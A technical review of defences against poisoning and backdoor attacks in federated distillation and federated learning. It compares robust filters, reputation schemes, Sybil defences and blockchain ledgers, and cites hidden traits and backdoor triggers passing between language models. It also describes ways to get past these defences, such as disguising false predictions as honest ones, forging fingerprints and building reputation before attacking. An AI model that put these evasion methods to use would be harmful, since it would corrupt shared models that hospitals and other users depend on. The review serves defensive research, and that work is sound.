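A group whose clients use different architectures is probably safer from traits hidden in numbers. It is still exposed to bias in readable text and to some backdoors in logits, since the trigger for French answers passed from Llama 2 to Mistral. Many groups may instead start from copies of the same open model. This is convenient, but it is the condition under which Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits pass between models.

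A record of contributions would be more useful if the clients exchanged readable text than if they exchanged number sequences. If someone later notices that the shared model keeps recommending Gibble Shopping, they can search a text log for the name and may trace it to a client within minutes. A log of 40,000 number sequences would contain nothing to search for. To find the source of a preference for maples, an investigator would have to train a separate model on each client's numbers and ask it about trees.

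## Filtering suspicious predictions within a round

A server can also defend a group by comparing the predictions that arrive in one round and reducing the influence of those that stand out. It has to see each client's predictions separately, but it doesn't need to know who the clients are or what they sent before. If this filtering were enough, traceability would add little protection.

These filters mostly rely on honest clients being in the majority and making roughly similar predictions. When both conditions hold, the filters can recover much of the accuracy that an attack would otherwise remove. In many real groups, however, honest clients' predictions are not that similar.

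### The geometric median and Cronus

The simplest filters replace the average with some kind of median. For one public input, the geometric median of the predictions $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$ is the probability vector with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|Y_i - y\|_2$$

Each prediction in effect pulls the result towards itself. In an average, the pull grows with distance, so extreme predictions have more effect, whereas in the geometric median every prediction pulls equally hard at any distance. In the earlier cat example, one attacker among five clients raises the average probability of truck to 20%, but the geometric median is exactly the honest prediction because the four honest clients together pull harder than the attacker. If all honest clients agree perfectly, a minority of attackers has no effect, even if the clients send raw logits.

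Another option is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each class separately. Roux and colleagues reject it for predictions because the result may not be a valid probability vector. In their example, the medians add up to 0.9 rather than 1.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Client B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Client C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
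| Median | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This defect seems minor. The server can divide the medians by 0.9, and if it doesn't, training with cross-entropy gives the image 10% less weight. The problem is worse if three clients are each certain of a different class. Each of those classes then has the values 1, 0 and 0, so all the medians are zero and the server can't rescale them.

Cronus, an older defence for federated distillation, discards predictions instead. Attackers who want to move the average without sending obvious outliers must all shift their predictions in the same direction, which increases the variance along that direction. For each input, Cronus finds the direction of greatest variance and removes the most outlying 25% of predictions along it. It then recalculates the direction and removes more, until half the original predictions remain.

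Roux and colleagues tested the geometric median and Cronus against random labels, LMA (voting for the least likely class) and CPA (voting for the least similar class), again with nine malicious clients out of 20. The table shows the final accuracy in percent. Without attackers, accuracy was 80.2% on CINIC-10 and 87.7% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus |
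|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, random labels | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 |
| CINIC-10, LMA | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| CINIC-10, CPA | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 84.6 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10, LMA | 73.4 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10, CPA | 68.4 | 78.4 | 74.5 |

The geometric median recovered between half and four fifths of the accuracy lost to LMA and CPA, which is a good result with so many attackers. Calculating the medians for 100,000 images took only 0.15 seconds per round. The same calculation is often impractical for model weights because each client sends millions of them.

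Cronus did worse in every row, perhaps because it always discards half the predictions, including honest ones. A 45% share of attackers is also hard for Cronus to handle. If the attackers form one tight group and the honest clients another, the attackers are only slightly further from the overall average (55% of the gap between the groups, compared with 45% for the honest clients). An unusual honest prediction can easily be further from the average than the attackers' predictions are.

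Attackers can also disguise their predictions as honest ones. Roux and colleagues designed a disguise called HIPS, in which the attackers copy the most damaging honest prediction for each image. Each false prediction is then identical to one that an honest client sent, so a filter that uses only the predictions for that image can't tell them apart. The disguise weakened both attacks against a plain average but made them more effective against the geometric median and Cronus. ExpGuard, their own defence, also uses each client's behaviour on other images and in earlier rounds.

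### Distance from the largest group

Yu and colleagues also look beyond single images. Their server compares each client's average behaviour on a whole class:

1. For each client, it averages the logits for all public inputs of a class, such as the digit 7.
2. It sorts the clients' averages for that class into clusters and assumes that the largest cluster is honest.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between each client's average and the centre of the largest cluster. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
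4. A softmax turns the similarities into weights. The server averages each client's weights over all classes and uses the result to combine the logits.

Yu and colleagues ran the tests on handwritten digits, divided equally among the clients, 30% of which were malicious. Their graphs show accuracy close to the level without an attack for all three distillation designs and all three attacks they tried.

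They argue that an attacker's weight tends towards zero, but this depends on the softmax temperature. At a temperature of 1, a client with a similarity of −1 gets about 14% of the weight of a client with a similarity of 1. The first client could make up for that by multiplying its logits by 7.4, since cosine similarity ignores their size. At a temperature of 0.1, its weight would be negligible.

Class averages can also hide a narrow attack. The public dataset had 4,000 images of digits, or about 400 per class. If an attacker falsified its predictions for four images in a class, keeping them within the normal range of values, the class average would change by about 1%. Those four predictions might be enough to create a backdoor if the images contained the trigger.

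### Comparing models by a small fingerprint

A server could give each client a test designed to bring out differences between models, instead of comparing predictions on public inputs. *LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) develops such a test for systems that share weights. It modifies Krum, an established filter that keeps the client whose weights have the smallest total distance from those of its nearest neighbours.

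Krum has to read every client's weights, which conflicts with secure aggregation, a family of methods that reveal only the sum of all contributions. (SVAFD tries to combine secure aggregation with a filter for predictions.) Krum also works only if all clients use the same architecture. LiBRA therefore compares small fingerprints instead of weights:

1. The client generates ten images of random noise for each class.
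2. It adjusts each image to raise the logit that its own model gives to that class.
3. It runs the adjusted images through the model and averages the logits for each class.
4. It sends these averages to the server. For ten classes they form a 10 × 10 table, which takes up 400 bytes.

The server then applies Krum or one of two related rules to the fingerprints. It still averages the weights of the clients it selects, so LiBRA is only one part of a system.

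Tijani and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, but each round included 10 or 12 clients, of which exactly two were malicious. They tested two backdoors and two kinds of false labels on three combinations of dataset and model. In the 11 settings where the attack worked without a defence, LiBRA kept the attack success rate below 18%. The table shows one of these settings, a backdoor with a nine-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several clients, three in this case.

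| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.2 | 99.7 |
| Krum, weights | 71.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum, fingerprints | 76.2 | 8.7 |
| Multi-Krum, weights | 77.8 | 10.1 |
| Multi-Krum, fingerprints | 81.3 | 8.5 |

A separate test compared fingerprints of 100 numbers with full weights of up to 4.9 million numbers on the same set of updates. A randomly chosen malicious client looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one at least 98.8% of the time with fingerprints, and at least 99.3% with weights. Rules that blended all the updates instead of excluding clients did badly. With the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, both backdoors kept success rates of 86% or more.

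The tests were easy in some respects, though, because all clients had similar data and, within each test, the same architecture. LiBRA should be able to compare different architectures, which would make it useful in federated distillation, but Tijani and colleagues haven't tested this yet. Computing the fingerprint is also slow for clients, taking between 78% and 217% of the time they spent on a round of training.

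The most serious gap is that clients report their own fingerprints, so an attacker could upload poisoned weights with a fingerprint computed from a clean model. Tijani and colleagues leave this forgery to future work, along with attacks that shape the poisoned weights so that their real fingerprint looks benign. An attacker would have many ways to do the latter, since the weights of the paper's largest model can change in more than four million independent directions with almost no effect on the fingerprint.

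Forgery would be a bigger problem in federated distillation, because a server that receives only predictions has no model from which to recompute a suspicious fingerprint. An attacker could send it an honest fingerprint together with false predictions. A server that receives weights could recompute the fingerprint, although it would have to read the weights to do so.

### Guarantees that depend on agreement

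Tijani and colleagues also prove that their selection rule excludes all attackers if their fingerprints are far enough from the honest ones. With two attackers among ten clients and the simplest version of the rule, the guarantee requires every attacker's fingerprint to be at least 10% further from each honest one than the two most different honest fingerprints are from each other. The required distance therefore grows as the honest clients differ more.

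Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, prove something similar for predictions. They study systems that combine several clients' answers to a query but don't train on the result. Up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may give false answers, and different clients may do so each time, so past behaviour is no guide. For each class, the server takes a trimmed mean of the clients' probabilities. The honest average's top class is certain to win if its lead over the runner-up is at least

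$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa n}{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)\sigma, \qquad \kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

Here, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clients' true predictions for the class they disagree about most. With 17 clients, the required lead is about 1.8σ for one attacker, 5.6σ for four and 19.5σ for seven. No lead can exceed 100 percentage points, so with four attackers the guarantee is useless once σ reaches 18 points, though the filter may still work.

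Dhasade and colleagues then tested several rules on uneven data with 17 clients, four of them malicious. The table shows each rule's accuracy, in percent, under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.6 | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| Geometric median | 25.4 | 39.0 | 52.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.8 | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2 | 44.9 | 55.3 |
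| DeepSet-TM | 48.2 | 49.6 | 77.5 |

The geometric median was hardly better than a plain average on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on the other two datasets. It helped against weaker attacks. Under LMA on CIFAR-100, for example, it scored 75.4%, compared with 66.6% for the average. But in nearly every case, the most damaging attack was one in which the attacker knew the server's rule and optimised the false predictions against it.

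DeepSet-TM is Dhasade and colleagues' own method. A small neural network processes each client's prediction separately, the server combines the results with a trimmed mean, and a second network chooses the class. During training, the server repeatedly picks a few clients at random, replaces their predictions with the most damaging ones it can find, and trains both networks to output the correct class despite them.

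The networks treat the predictions as an unordered set, so they can't learn to give particular clients more weight. The improvement therefore doesn't come from knowing which client sent which prediction. However, the server needs labelled examples that resemble the clients' data. Dhasade and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for this, but many groups that use federated distillation have only unlabelled public inputs.

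### When honest clients disagree

Filters work least well on honest clients that have information the others lack. Suppose five hospitals assess a scan, and only one has seen many cases of a rare illness. The table shows their predictions in percent.

| | Common illness A | Common illness B | Rare illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four ordinary hospitals | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Specialist hospital | 2.5 | 2.5 | 95 |
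| Plain average | 32.5 | 28.5 | 39 |
| Geometric median | 40 | 35 | 25 |

If the patient has the rare illness, the average gives the right answer and the geometric median gives the wrong one, because it ignores the only expert. Suppose instead that the patient has illness A and the fifth hospital is an attacker that sends the same numbers. The geometric median is then right and the average is wrong. The server receives the same five predictions in both cases, so any rule that uses only these predictions must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one.

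More sophisticated statistics can't solve this, because the server needs other information, such as correct labels for similar scans. It would also help to know that the fifth hospital is a specialist centre for this illness, which is an argument for knowing who contributed what. However, an attacker that took over the centre would benefit from the same trust.

A filter can also make an attack easier when honest clients disagree. In the earlier example of a truck photo, half the honest clients predict 90% truck and 5% car, and the other half predict 20% truck and 60% car. With a plain average, attackers must control about 18% of the clients to make car the top class, but with the geometric median, one attacker alongside ten honest clients is enough. The two honest groups balance each other, so a single vote for car moves the result to the second group's prediction of 20% truck and 60% car.

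Clustering has a similar weakness. Six attackers who send identical predictions form the largest cluster if the 14 honest clients split into groups of five, five and four. Yu and colleagues' defence would then treat the attackers as the honest group, although they make up only 30% of the clients.

When clients have different data, a filter can discard much of the useful information in their predictions, even without a strong attack. Dhasade and colleagues tested ten clients, three of them malicious, with very uneven data. Under a mild attack, plain averaging reached 75.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the coordinate-wise median reached 45.6%. Roux and colleagues report better results for filters, but their clients had similar data.

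In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested how uneven data affects filters for weight updates. A fifth of the clients tried to plant a backdoor, poisoning only about 1% of their data to avoid detection. DROPlet sorts the updates into two clusters and penalises clients that often fall into the suspicious one, and DROP adds a cleansing step. The table shows the attack success rate in percent. EMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits.

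| Defence and dataset | Similar data | Slightly uneven | Moderately uneven | Very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, EMNIST | 1.0 | 2.5 | 16.8 | 80.8 |
| DROPlet, EMNIST | 1.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 93.0 |
| DROP, EMNIST | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 16.5 |
| DROP, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 80.6 | 93.0 | 88.7 |

As expected, Multi-Krum's protection fades as honest clients become more different from one another. DROPlet's sudden failure is more surprising, because at the "slightly uneven" level a client's share of each class typically varies by only about 10%. But attackers who poison 1% of their data also differ very little from everyone else, so small differences among honest clients may be enough to hide them.

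A filter called FLARE didn't follow this pattern. On EMNIST, the attack success rate against it was 64% with similar data, 4% with slightly uneven data and 84% with very uneven data. Differences between single cells of such tables probably don't mean much.

Attackers can also outnumber honest clients in a single round, even if they are a minority overall. If 40 out of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at random, attackers have a majority in about 10% of rounds. (Syros and colleagues estimate about a third, but they treat an upper bound on the probability as a lower bound.) A filter that accepts the majority's predictions would then exclude the honest clients, so DROP also keeps a penalty score for each client across rounds.

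### Distillation as a cleansing step

Some weight-sharing systems use distillation to remove a backdoor. In DROP, the server generates synthetic images and trains a copy of the shared model to match the average logits of the client models that passed its filter. On CIFAR-10, when clients held similar data, the attack success rate was 91.3% with DROPlet, which omits the distillation step, and 1.3% with the step added. Distillation also caused a large drop in accuracy, from 87.5% to 76.1%, and it failed to remove the backdoor when clients' data was uneven.

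*Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) filters the client models first, then distils the remaining ones into the shared model using unlabelled images. They report accuracy above 80% and attack success rates below 17%, even when data was uneven across clients and up to 60% of clients were malicious. The filter doesn't need an honest majority because it selects the cluster closest to the current shared model, not the largest one. Without distillation, the attack success rate stayed low but accuracy dropped by about 20%. With distillation alone, the defence failed as the share of attackers rose. The protection therefore came from the filter, whereas in DROP's hardest test with similar data it came from distillation. The attacks may explain this difference, since Alharbi and colleagues' attackers poisoned half their data and were probably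 much easier to detect.

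## Weighting clients by reputation

DROP's penalty score is a simple form of reputation. A reputation score summarises a client's past conduct and sets its present influence. A one-round filter can't use the fact that a slight outlier was also a slight outlier in the previous nine rounds. Reputation schemes use it by repeating a loop:

1. Score the client's contribution in this round.
2. Update the client's record with the score.
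3. Use the record to set the client's next weight, or to decide whether it may take part at all.

The loop needs traceability in a basic form, because someone has to link each contribution to a lasting identity.

### ExpGuard

In ExpGuard, the defence by Roux and colleagues, the server updates the weight $p_i$ of client $i$ in each round $t$ with

$$p_i^{t+1} = p_i^t \, e^{-\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the client's outlier score for that round. It then takes a weighted average of the predictions. Suppose two clients start with equal weights, and one scores 0.1 in every round while the other scores 0.5. The second client loses about a third of its relative weight per round. After ten rounds it has $e^{-4}$, or about 1.8%, of the first client's weight.

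The outlier score can come from any robust aggregation rule. In the version that worked best, the server finds the direction in which the predictions vary most, as Cronus does, and measures how far out each client lies along it. Unlike Cronus, this version keeps every client and scores each one on the whole public dataset. An honest client may be the furthest out on a few hard images, but attackers who push predictions in the same direction on every image stand out across 90,000 images.

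ExpGuard needs clients to keep the same identity from round to round, but it doesn't need a ledger. The server only has to store one number per client.

The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of plain averaging under the same three attacks, again with nine malicious clients out of 20.

| Attack | CINIC-10, average | CINIC-10, ExpGuard | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, ExpGuard | Clothing1M, average | Clothing1M, ExpGuard |
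|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 69.4 | 68.7 |
| LMA | 54.6 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 40.3 | 68.3 |
| CPA | 45.9 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 85.5 | 33.7 | 68.5 |

ExpGuard recovered most of the lost accuracy on all three datasets. It was least effective on CIFAR-100, where it raised accuracy under LMA from 41.8% to 57.2%, compared with 66.8% without attackers.

Attackers can avoid a bad record by copying honest predictions, as in HIPS. Under HIPS, accuracy with ExpGuard fell to about 73% on CINIC-10 and to between 46% and 49% on CIFAR-100, slightly below a plain average. Roux and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by its worst result, since nobody knows the attack in advance. On CINIC-10, ExpGuard's worst result is 72.9%, far above the plain average's 45.9%.

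It's less clear that the benefit comes from the record of past rounds. Roux and colleagues also combined ExpGuard's weights with simpler outlier scores. The table shows the percentage accuracy on CINIC-10 for each score alone and with ExpGuard.

| Rule | LMA, alone | LMA, with ExpGuard | CPA, alone | CPA, with ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 54.6 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Geometric median | 75.0 | 73.8 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
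| Cronus | 71.1 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 66.1 |

Roux and colleagues write that ExpGuard significantly improves all the rules, but in these figures it changes almost nothing. That makes sense for the plain average, because attackers and honest clients are about equally far from it, so the score can't tell them apart even over ten rounds. The good results came only with the better score, and the paper doesn't test that score without the history.

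The scale of the score also affects ExpGuard's weights. If the server adds up distances over 90,000 images without rescaling, an average difference of 0.001 per image comes to 90, and one client's weight drops to almost zero in a single round. ExpGuard would then behave much like a one-round filter.

### Reputation in hospitals and sensor networks

FedRMD, which *A data sharing method for remote medical system* (2023) introduced, uses reputation as an entry requirement. Hospitals train on chest X-rays and share their predictions. A doctor or institution publishes a training task with a minimum reputation, and only hospitals that meet it can join. Each hospital has a peer node, and these nodes jointly run a ledger and calculate the reputations. They start from the number of positive results $P$ and negative results $N$ in a hospital's record:

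$$R_{\text{recent}} = \frac{P+1}{P+N+2}$$

This is the Beta reputation formula, which comes from research on electronic commerce. A hospital with no record gets 0.5, and one with ten positive results and no negative ones gets 0.92. The final reputation is

$$R_{\text{final}} = \lambda R_{\text{initial}} + R_{\text{recent}} \times \frac{\text{tasks joined}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

where λ is the weight of the initial reputation (not the distillation weight from earlier) and shrinks as training goes on. The last factor is the incentive, since a hospital that wants to be chosen has to take part often.

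Once the initial reputation has faded, a hospital that joined one task in ten and had only good results scores less than 0.1, while a hospital that joined every task and had as many bad results as good ones scores 0.5. A minimum of 0.2, one of the values in the paper's experiment, would exclude the first hospital and include the second.

The formulas also don't define a positive result, and defining one is the hardest part of the problem. FedRMD takes a plain average of the predictions from hospitals above the minimum reputation, so those hospitals all count equally. Updated reputations apply only from the next task, so a hospital that starts cheating can continue until the current task ends.

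In the poisoning test, the researchers assigned each hospital a reputation between 0 and 1 and tried excluding those below a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. Training loss was lower with a minimum than without one, and lowest at 0.5. This is evidence that excluding badly rated hospitals helps. Because the reputations weren't based on the hospitals' conduct, the test doesn't show whether the formula would give attackers bad ratings.

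In *RIFLE*, the scheme for small connected devices, the server compares each client's predictions on the public dataset with its own. It measures the difference as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and makes the client's weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{KL}_i}$$

If the server gives a class a probability of 1% and an attacker gives it 100%, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or 4.6. The attacker then keeps about 18% of the weight of a client that fully agrees with the server. This penalty is mild and depends only on the current round.

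In a second check, the server tests whether the divergence has shrunk since the previous round. If it hasn't, the client may be malicious. This check could miss an attacker, because a successful attack moves the server's predictions towards the attacker's and so shrinks the divergence. It could also flag an honest client that has learned something unusual, because the server's predictions may never move towards that client's.

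The reported results are still good. With uneven data, the attack success rate against RIFLE was 12% on handwritten digits, 16% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100, slightly lower than the best rival's 14%, 21% and 24%. RIFLE wrongly flagged 2% to 7% of honest clients, while that rival flagged 23% on CIFAR-100. However, the paper doesn't give the number of malicious clients, so it's hard to tell how demanding the test was.

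Some schemes leave part of the scoring to the client. *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation* (2026) calculates trust from each client's loss and acknowledges that this works only if clients report their losses honestly.

### Good conduct followed by an attack

An attacker can build up a good reputation and then attack with the extra weight it brings. In ExpGuard, a client that sends something close to the group's usual average might score 0 for ten rounds while honest clients score 0.1, which would give it 2.7 times the weight of an honest client. If nine such clients out of 20 start attacking in round 11 and score 0.5 from then on, they have about 60% of the total weight in that round, compared with 45% without reputation weighting. Their share doesn't fall below 45% until the third round of the attack. Capping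 every client at its starting share would remove the advantage.

The Beta formula reacts much more slowly. A hospital with 50 good results needs 51 bad ones before its recent reputation drops below 0.5.

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) measured this delay in a system that exchanges model updates. One participant behaved well for 100 epochs and then turned malicious. Its reputation fell quickly at first, but took until about epoch 260 to settle at the level of the other bad participants.

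One remedy is to give recent conduct more weight. In *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026), the current round counts for 20% of the trust score and history for 80%. If a client with a perfect trust score then earned zero each round, its trust score would fall below half after four rounds. But it could regain its reputation at a similar speed, and the paper leaves to future work the question of stability under attacks that adapt to the rule.

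*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) makes trust slow to gain and quick to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a client gains 0.05 when a filter accepts its contribution and loses 0.2 when the filter rejects it. An attacker can then cheat in one round out of five, get caught every time and still keep its reputation steady. An honest client that the filter wrongly rejects in more than one round out of five will lose its reputation. With harsher penalties, an attacker must cheat less often to keep its reputation, but each wrongful rejection also does more damage to an honest client's reputation.

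Weighting clients by reputation doesn't help much against a backdoor, because the attacker can behave well on every input the server scores. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tests trust scores against backdoors in intrusion detection. In its main design, the server scores clients on clean data that it holds, and can also factor in their records from earlier rounds. A comparison version also includes the backdoor's success rate in each client's model, which a server could measure only if it already knew the trigger.

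### New identities and crowds of false ones

A client with a bad reputation can try to return under a new name, so the reputation given to newcomers matters. In the co-utility scheme they start at zero, which makes a new identity worthless at first, though the researchers found that well-behaved newcomers could slowly build a reputation. In FedRMD, newcomers start at the average of the other hospitals, so an excluded hospital would benefit from rejoining under a new name. FedRMD presumably relies on its ledger's known membership to prevent this. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client starts with the maximum score of 1, so an attacker who can rejoin freely can quickly escape a bad reputation.

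The same choice matters when one attacker registers many false identities, called Sybils. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) gives new identities a reputation of 0.5. If established clients have a reputation near 1 and weight is proportional to reputation, two new identities have about as much weight as one established client. In the paper's tests of whether the group correctly accepted or rejected a new model, starting newcomers at 0.5 still worked better than making each one solve a puzzle that took five seconds of computing time. But the puzzle is a weak deterrent, since an attacker could register 1,000 identities in 83 minutes on one processor.

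*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) proposes FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose model updates are suspiciously similar. Most filters do the opposite and favour clients that agree. *ProDiGy* (2025) combines the two ideas by multiplying a score for closeness to other clients by a score for dissimilarity, because colluding attackers can fool a similarity test by sending nearly identical updates.

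FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients that send similar updates. This rule seems harder to apply to predictions. Two honest clients' weight updates nearly always differ, but their predictions for a clear photo of a cat may be almost the same. The rule could therefore penalise honest clients because their correct predictions are similar.

Checking clients' identities before they join is a more direct defence than weighting them by reputation. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested an identity gate in a system that exchanges model updates. The gate rejected every contribution from Sybils, and the model's AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack. Without the gate, the coordinate-wise median collapsed when Sybils made up half the group.

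The gate gave much less protection against attacks by registered clients. When the largest client flipped its labels, the AUC was 0.886 and 0.874 in two runs but 0.480 in a third. When the two largest clients did so, it was 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. The gate correctly identified these clients but did not check their updates, and the system gave those updates the most weight because the clients had the most data.

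Stakes, which make an identity expensive to lose, are another remedy and usually rely on a ledger.

### False ratings

If clients rate one another, an attacker can give honest clients bad ratings or its accomplices good ones. Von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024) call this badmouthing in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*. Participants in their system exchange model weights and share ratings of each other, and a program on a ledger combines the ratings. Sharing lets a client learn about a bad participant before dealing with it. They report that the system withstood poisoned models and badmouthing in tests with handwritten digits, but they assume that fewer than half the participants are malicious.

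Taking the median of the ratings limits the damage under the same condition. Suppose five honest clients rate another client 0.9 and two attackers rate it 0. The average is 0.64, but the median is still 0.9. *Multi-Factor Trust-Driven Secure Communication Model for Cloud-Based Digital Twins* (2026) puts this method's limit at 50% colluding raters.

Clients can also keep their ratings to themselves. In *DFL* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2023), each participant tests its neighbours' models on its own data and stores the resulting reputations locally. This stops false ratings from spreading, but it also stops participants from warning each other.

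*Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents TPFed, a distillation scheme that combines peer rankings with direct testing. Clients publish rankings of their peers, which others use only to decide whom to ask for predictions. To stop clients from adjusting their rankings after seeing everyone else's, TPFed requires each one to first publish a code that fixes its ranking and reveal the ranking later. Each client then tests the predictions it receives on labelled reference data and reduces a peer's weight exponentially as the peer's error grows. Colluding clients can push a bad peer up the rankings, but its predictions will get little weight if they do badly on the reference data.

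Attackers might memorise the right answers to the reference inputs, so clients randomly change each input before sending it. The designers argue that an attacker good enough to pass anyway must be contributing valid knowledge. This argument is convincing for untargeted poisoning, but not for backdoors.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A reputation scheme can turn a filter's small errors into large ones. Suppose ExpGuard gives a specialist hospital a score of 0.2 in every round because its patients are different, and gives the other hospitals 0.1. After ten rounds the specialist hospital has 37% of the weight of an ordinary hospital, and after 50 rounds less than 1%. It can regain influence only by scoring lower than the others, which would probably mean giving up the knowledge that made it useful.

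Such mistakes also occur in experiments. In the co-utility experiment, about 20% of the updates that the system discarded were good. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, a failed round lowers the reputation of every client that took part, including honest ones, and they recover slowly in later successful rounds. If a failure halved a client's score and each success raised it by 10%, recovery would take eight successful rounds.

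*FedMHAR* (2026) sets a minimum trust level so that no client loses all its influence, but this also protects attackers. If the minimum were 10% of an ordinary client's weight, nine known attackers alongside 11 honest clients would keep about 8% of the total weight, which seems tolerable. But 100 Sybils at the minimum would have nearly half the weight alongside the same honest clients, so a minimum is safe only if the group controls who can join.

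A better remedy may be to stop giving each client a single reputation that everybody uses. *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (Lanier, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lets each device decide which neighbours are useful to it. The device sends them images whose correct labels it knows and records their accuracy on each class. A small neural network turns this accuracy, the similarity of their class mixes and a few other measures into weights. If the neighbours' predictions are less accurate than the device's own on the classes it cares about, the device also learns less from them overall.

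With 50 devices, uneven data and mixed architectures, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.1% for devices that trained alone and 86.5% with the learned weights. Hedge, which updates weights exponentially as ExpGuard does but uses errors on labelled data, reached 82.1%. A hospital could use this method to discover that the specialist is worth listening to, even if every other hospital disagrees with the specialist, but only if it has a few confirmed cases of the rare illness.

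Each device also has to set aside some labelled data to test its neighbours. Lanier and colleagues included no malicious devices in their experiments and leave them to future work. A malicious neighbour could probably recognise test images that a device sends repeatedly, and answer only those honestly. TPFed's random changes to each input would make that harder.

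## Recording contributions on a ledger

ExpGuard stores only one score per client, but clients have to trust the server, because nobody else could tell if it changed or lost a score. A ledger gives many parties the same record and makes later changes to it visible. In FedRMD, the hospitals' reputations are kept on a ledger.

Most of these ledgers are blockchains, which group entries into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous block. This hash is a short code that changes if anything in the previous block changes. If someone alters an old entry, the hash of its block no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other parties can reject the altered copy.

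### One round on a ledger

Designs differ, but a typical round of federated distillation on a ledger goes as follows:

1. Each client runs its model on the public inputs and signs its predictions with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.
2. The client puts the predictions on the ledger, or stores them elsewhere and puts only their hash on the ledger.
3. A committee of participants checks the entries, or a smart contract does. A smart contract is a program that the ledger's computers run automatically.
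4. The contract or a chosen participant combines the accepted predictions.
5. The computers that maintain the ledger agree on the result and add it to the record, and the clients download it.

The survey *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways for computers to agree on what to add to a ledger. In the first, computers qualify to add a block by having some resource. Under proof of work, the first computer to solve a difficult puzzle adds the block. Under proof of stake, a participant's chance of being chosen grows with the amount of the ledger's currency it holds. The second way is voting. In PBFT, a common voting protocol, more than two thirds of the voting computers must approve each step.

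Anyone can join an open ledger such as Bitcoin's, while a permissioned ledger admits only authorised members. Hospitals and drug companies would presumably want a permissioned ledger. In some designs every client helps to maintain the ledger, and in others a few powerful machines do it, which is faster but less transparent.

### What a record can and can't establish

A signed entry shows which key the predictions came from, when they were sent, and that nobody has altered them since. The client can't replace a prediction after seeing the result or later deny having sent it. If the predictions themselves are available and not just their hashes, any client can recompute the average, so the malicious server that Wen and colleagues worry about can't return a false one unnoticed. Training can also continue if one machine fails.

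But none of this shows that the predictions are true. Suppose the attacker in the earlier cat example signs its logits of 5, 3 and 99 and puts them on the ledger. The smart contract averages the five clients' logits and gets 19 for truck, and every computer that repeats the calculation gets the same result. The ledger has worked as designed, but the training target it protects from tampering is already poisoned. The signature also doesn't prove that the client meant to cheat, since someone who has hacked a hospital's server can sign with the hospital's key.

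When the ledger's computers agree, they have run the same calculation on the same data. They can reject poisoned contributions only if that calculation checks the content. Akram, Gritti and colleagues write in *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* that defences against poisoning mostly rely on detecting anomalies or on robust estimators, both of which an ordinary server can use. To measure what a ledger adds, researchers would have to run the same check with and without one, which they rarely do.

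A small group may not need a blockchain to get most of the benefits of a record. For example, seven companies could each sign a hash of their predictions and send it to the other six, so that all of them hold the same evidence.

### Ledgers designed for distillation

In *HBMD-FL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use distillation so that clients can have different architectures, and replace the central server with a blockchain. Their system rejects poisoned contributions using a validation algorithm combined with cross-validation. They report that it resists poisoning attacks while losing less than 3% of model accuracy.

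How good that result is depends on the attack and the share of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the undefended average in Roux and colleagues' tests lost about three points to random labels but 19 to CPA. The figure also doesn't isolate the blockchain's effect. Measuring that would require a second run with the same validation on an ordinary server.

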